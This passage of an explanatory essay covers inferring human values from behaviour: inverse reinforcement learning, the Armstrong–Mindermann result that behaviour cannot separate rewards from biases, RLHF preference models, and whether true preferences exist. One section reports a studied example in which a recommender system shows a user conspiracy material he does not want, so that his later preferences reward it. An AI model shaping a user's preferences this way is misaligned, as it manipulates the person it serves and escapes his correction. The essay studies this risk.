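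By this standard, a domain stops being narrow when the system faces choices that nobody can rank without the person's own judgment. This can happen within a single application. A travel assistant can safely treat paying extra for an identical ticket as a mistake, but it has no such basis for deciding whether someone who visits their parents every summer would be happier at the beach.

### Why more data and simpler explanations don't settle it

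Better prediction is a poor way to find a missing bias because a perfect predictor reproduces mistakes and values alike. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an extreme example. Suppose we define the reward for each action as the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log P(a \mid s)$$

A noisily rational planner with these rewards reproduces the person's behavior exactly. For someone who smokes on 99 evenings out of 100, smoking gets a reward of about −0.01 and not smoking about −4.6, but these values only encode how often the person smokes.

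Changing the circumstances can expose some errors of this kind. Suppose the person smokes mainly to avoid feeling ill the next day, and a new medicine prevents the illness. The restated rewards still predict 99 cigarettes in 100 evenings, but the true rewards predict fewer. The same survey cites a proof that observing someone in two environments, where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences, can determine their rewards up to a constant. No number of environments is enough, however, unless we already know how the person turns rewards into actions.

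Armstrong and Mindermann proved this with a short construction. Let p be a fully rational planner, which takes a reward function R and always chooses the action that R ranks highest. Now define an anti-rational planner, −p, which does whatever p would do if every reward had the opposite sign. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

For example, someone who always chooses tea over coffee may value tea at 1 and coffee at 0 and choose as well as possible, or value tea at −1 and coffee at 0 and choose as badly as possible. Both explanations predict the same choices on every menu, but an assistant that acted on the second would bring coffee.

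The problem goes well beyond reversed signs. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behavior, so behavior alone can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also used an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

#### Would a preference for simple explanations help?

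When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the reversed explanation is nearly as simple as the original, because flipping the signs takes only a few extra instructions.

Other bad explanations are also short. One is that the person wants nothing, and the planner outputs their actual behavior whatever the rewards are. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do, so each action they take has a reward of 1, every alternative has a reward of 0, and they never make a mistake. A program can produce either explanation by adding a few lines to a description of the behavior. A sensible explanation has to include much more, such as how much anchoring changes what this person will pay for wine. Armstrong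 and Mindermann therefore expect it to be longer, and a system that preferred short explanations would reject it.

This last step is a conjecture and may be wrong. The shortest description of someone's behavior might be a program with sensible wants and realistic biases, since something like that may produce the behavior. The bad explanations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. But the argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. It shows that simplicity can't reliably distinguish wanting something from wanting its opposite, and confusing the two is about the worst error a value learner could make.

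A designer can exclude the anti-rational planner by assuming that people generally try to get what they want, but this assumption doesn't settle the cases that matter most. The explanation "this person hates smoking and does it anyway" reverses the person's preference only for cigarettes, and it is roughly true of many smokers. A system that ruled out all such explanations would treat every addiction as a preference, but without some limit on them it could dismiss anything a person wants as an addiction.

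#### Someone has to say what counts as a mistake

The same result means that biases can't be learned without assumptions. When Shah and colleagues tested learned planners in small grids, their method inferred nearly worthless rewards with no starting assumption, but it worked once they assumed that people are close to rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what a person ought to have done and can't come from observation alone.

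Making weaker assumptions about how a person behaves limits what an observer can infer about their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes only that a person learns from experience until their average loss from mistakes is close to zero. In general, an observer can then infer the person's favorite action in each situation, but nothing about how they rank the others. For example, an assistant would know that someone's first choice is the train, but not whether they would rather drive or fly when the train is full.

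An assumption about the reward can replace an assumption about the planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of professional tennis servers in which the researchers assumed that the players wanted to win. This fixed the reward, so with some limits on the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could estimate how players thought serve direction affected their chances. Few decisions outside sports have such an obvious goal.

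People judge one another's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that a system could in principle acquire. But even experts don't always agree. Infante and colleagues recount how Leonard Savage, who helped found modern decision theory, responded to a famous pair of choices. He preferred a sure $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violate his own axioms. Savage sided with the axioms, although he still felt drawn to his first answers. When psychologists later gave similar problems to other people, those people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

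A hand-written list is one way to supply such judgments. A designer who puts hyperbolic discounting in the planner is asserting that Alice's delays are errors, not part of what she wants. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer learned biases to listed ones. A list at least makes the judgments visible, so other people can dispute them.

### Acting on an incomplete understanding

Shah came to think that a system may not need a complete account of human error. By the time the study of learned planners appeared in 2019, he doubted that a system would have to infer all of a person's values perfectly and then optimize them fully. An assistant could start with an adequate understanding, act on it, and keep learning. A bias missing from its model would then do harm only until someone noticed and corrected the omission.

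This is how people help one another, and it greatly reduces what the list has to do. But the person making the corrections has the same biases as the person the system observed. A student who expects a paper to take two weeks will approve an assistant's two-week schedule, and will do so again for the next paper. Such a system can correct mistakes that users recognize afterward if it gives later regrets more weight than earlier approval, but that weighting is another normative assumption.

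Users' preferences can also change, partly because of what the system does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. In the paper's model, the first recommendation of such material is worth −100 to Bob, and each later one is worth +100. A system that tries to satisfy him at each moment will therefore show him the material if it expects to make at least three recommendations. Afterward Bob will be pleased with the results and see no reason to correct the system.

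Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences can change. Each either encouraged unwanted influence or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people can usually help one another acceptably without a theory of whether the earlier or later self's preferences count. The example is a serious problem for any plan that relies on user approval alone, but it doesn't rule out correction as one safeguard among several.

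### Changing the question to fit the model

A designer can change how people give their answers instead of adding formulas to the model. For example, the designer can hide a suggested price until someone has named their own.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested more ambitious versions. They taught participants a game in which a vehicle loses points for moving and gains them for collecting coins and reaching a goal, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths. They aimed to make the answers fit one of the two models that Knox and colleagues had compared. In one model, people prefer the path that collects more points, and in the other, they prefer the path with better decisions.

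In the first experiment, 124 people compared paths. Some saw the points each path had earned, some saw how far each path fell short of ideal play, and the rest saw neither. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use these figures, but people's answers moved toward the model that matched the figure they saw. The inferred rewards also led to near-optimal play more often for most amounts of data. A real system couldn't display such figures, because it would need to know the person's rewards to calculate them.

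In the second experiment, the researchers used a more practical method and trained people to judge paths in a particular way. With ten people in each group, training made the answers fit both models better but improved the inferred rewards only for the decision-quality model. When the researchers trained people in one game and tested them in another, training still moved answers toward the points model but had no significant effect for the decision-quality model. They suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a new game left people tired. In a third experiment, they changed only the wording of the question, which helped for only some combinations of model and game.

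These results show that designers can reduce part of the mismatch between people and the model by influencing how people answer. The results are less useful for biases, because the study didn't address irrationality. Someone who misjudges how long a task will take will do so under either wording. There is also a risk that people will learn to give the answers the model expects without revealing any more about what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check for this because they had assigned the rewards themselves. When a model is learning people's own values, a better fit might mean only that training taught everyone to answer alike.

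Judging by published methods, current AI developers do not use explicit lists of biases in training, and reinforcement learning from human feedback still generally assumes that people are noisily rational. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against treating the learned reward as a measure of welfare. Training on comparisons identifies only differences in reward, and only for the kinds of answers people compared, so it can produce a useful assistant without establishing what is good for anyone.

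### Is there a clean line between a preference and a bias?

Every method so far assumes that people have definite preferences that their biases distort. Infante and colleagues doubt this. They describe an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups faced the same outcomes, so the difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

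A planner with a loss-aversion coefficient λ of about 2.3 treats the owners' price as inflated and infers a true value of $3.12. Nothing in the data supports that interpretation over the alternative, in which people undervalue things they have never owned, so the designer made the choice by putting λ in the planner.

Economists often define a person's true preferences as what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues test this definition with the example of Joe, who takes cake or fruit from a cafeteria counter depending on which is at the front. With all those improvements, Joe would know exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is, but he may still have no reason that settles whether enjoyment or health matters more. He could then take whichever is in front without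 making an error. If so, Joe has no true preference between them for a system to recover, even with a complete list of biases.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar view in AI research. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values when they face a choice, and that they can't always put those values on one scale. Someone deciding whether to leave a poor democracy for a rich dictatorship may find neither better, yet not be indifferent between them. A reward function can't represent this because it gives each option a number. They therefore consider reward learning suitable only for narrow tasks and for settings where people are willing to trade their values against one another. Elsewhere, they want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and they think the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards.

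Such standards can settle many cases without a theory of error. A good travel agent confirms the dates, points out that a fare is nonrefundable, and then books what the client asks for. But a good assistant also has to decide when a request is a slip to correct, a risk to mention, or a wish to respect. Even with an agreed standard, people would still have to make that judgment, though they would have a fairer way to make it than leaving it to one designer.

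The idea of a true preference also has defenders. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that people's preferences can be corrected without assuming a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person. Structural rationality is enough, and it concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how well the person reasons. On this account, someone who values the same mug at both $3.12 and $7.12 has a conflict to resolve, whatever caused it. This is a good reply to the charge of bad psychology, but it is less help to a reward learner, because settling on either price would remove the conflict. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that the main approaches differ in the axiom they use to infer welfare from behavior. Some assume that true preferences don't depend on context, and others that the consumer has the final say.

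The distinction between mistakes and preferences is still useful, even if it isn't always clean. An assistant that treated every choice as a genuine preference would keep its user on the most expensive energy tariff. A designer can sort choices into clear mistakes, clear preferences and open cases, and keep a range of values for the open cases. For example, the owner of a mug may value it differently when asked about selling it than when asked to choose between the mug and money. An assistant can recommend accepting $10, which is above both valuations, and refusing $2, which is below both. At $5, which is between them, it should ask the owner and expect the answer to depend partly on which question it asks.
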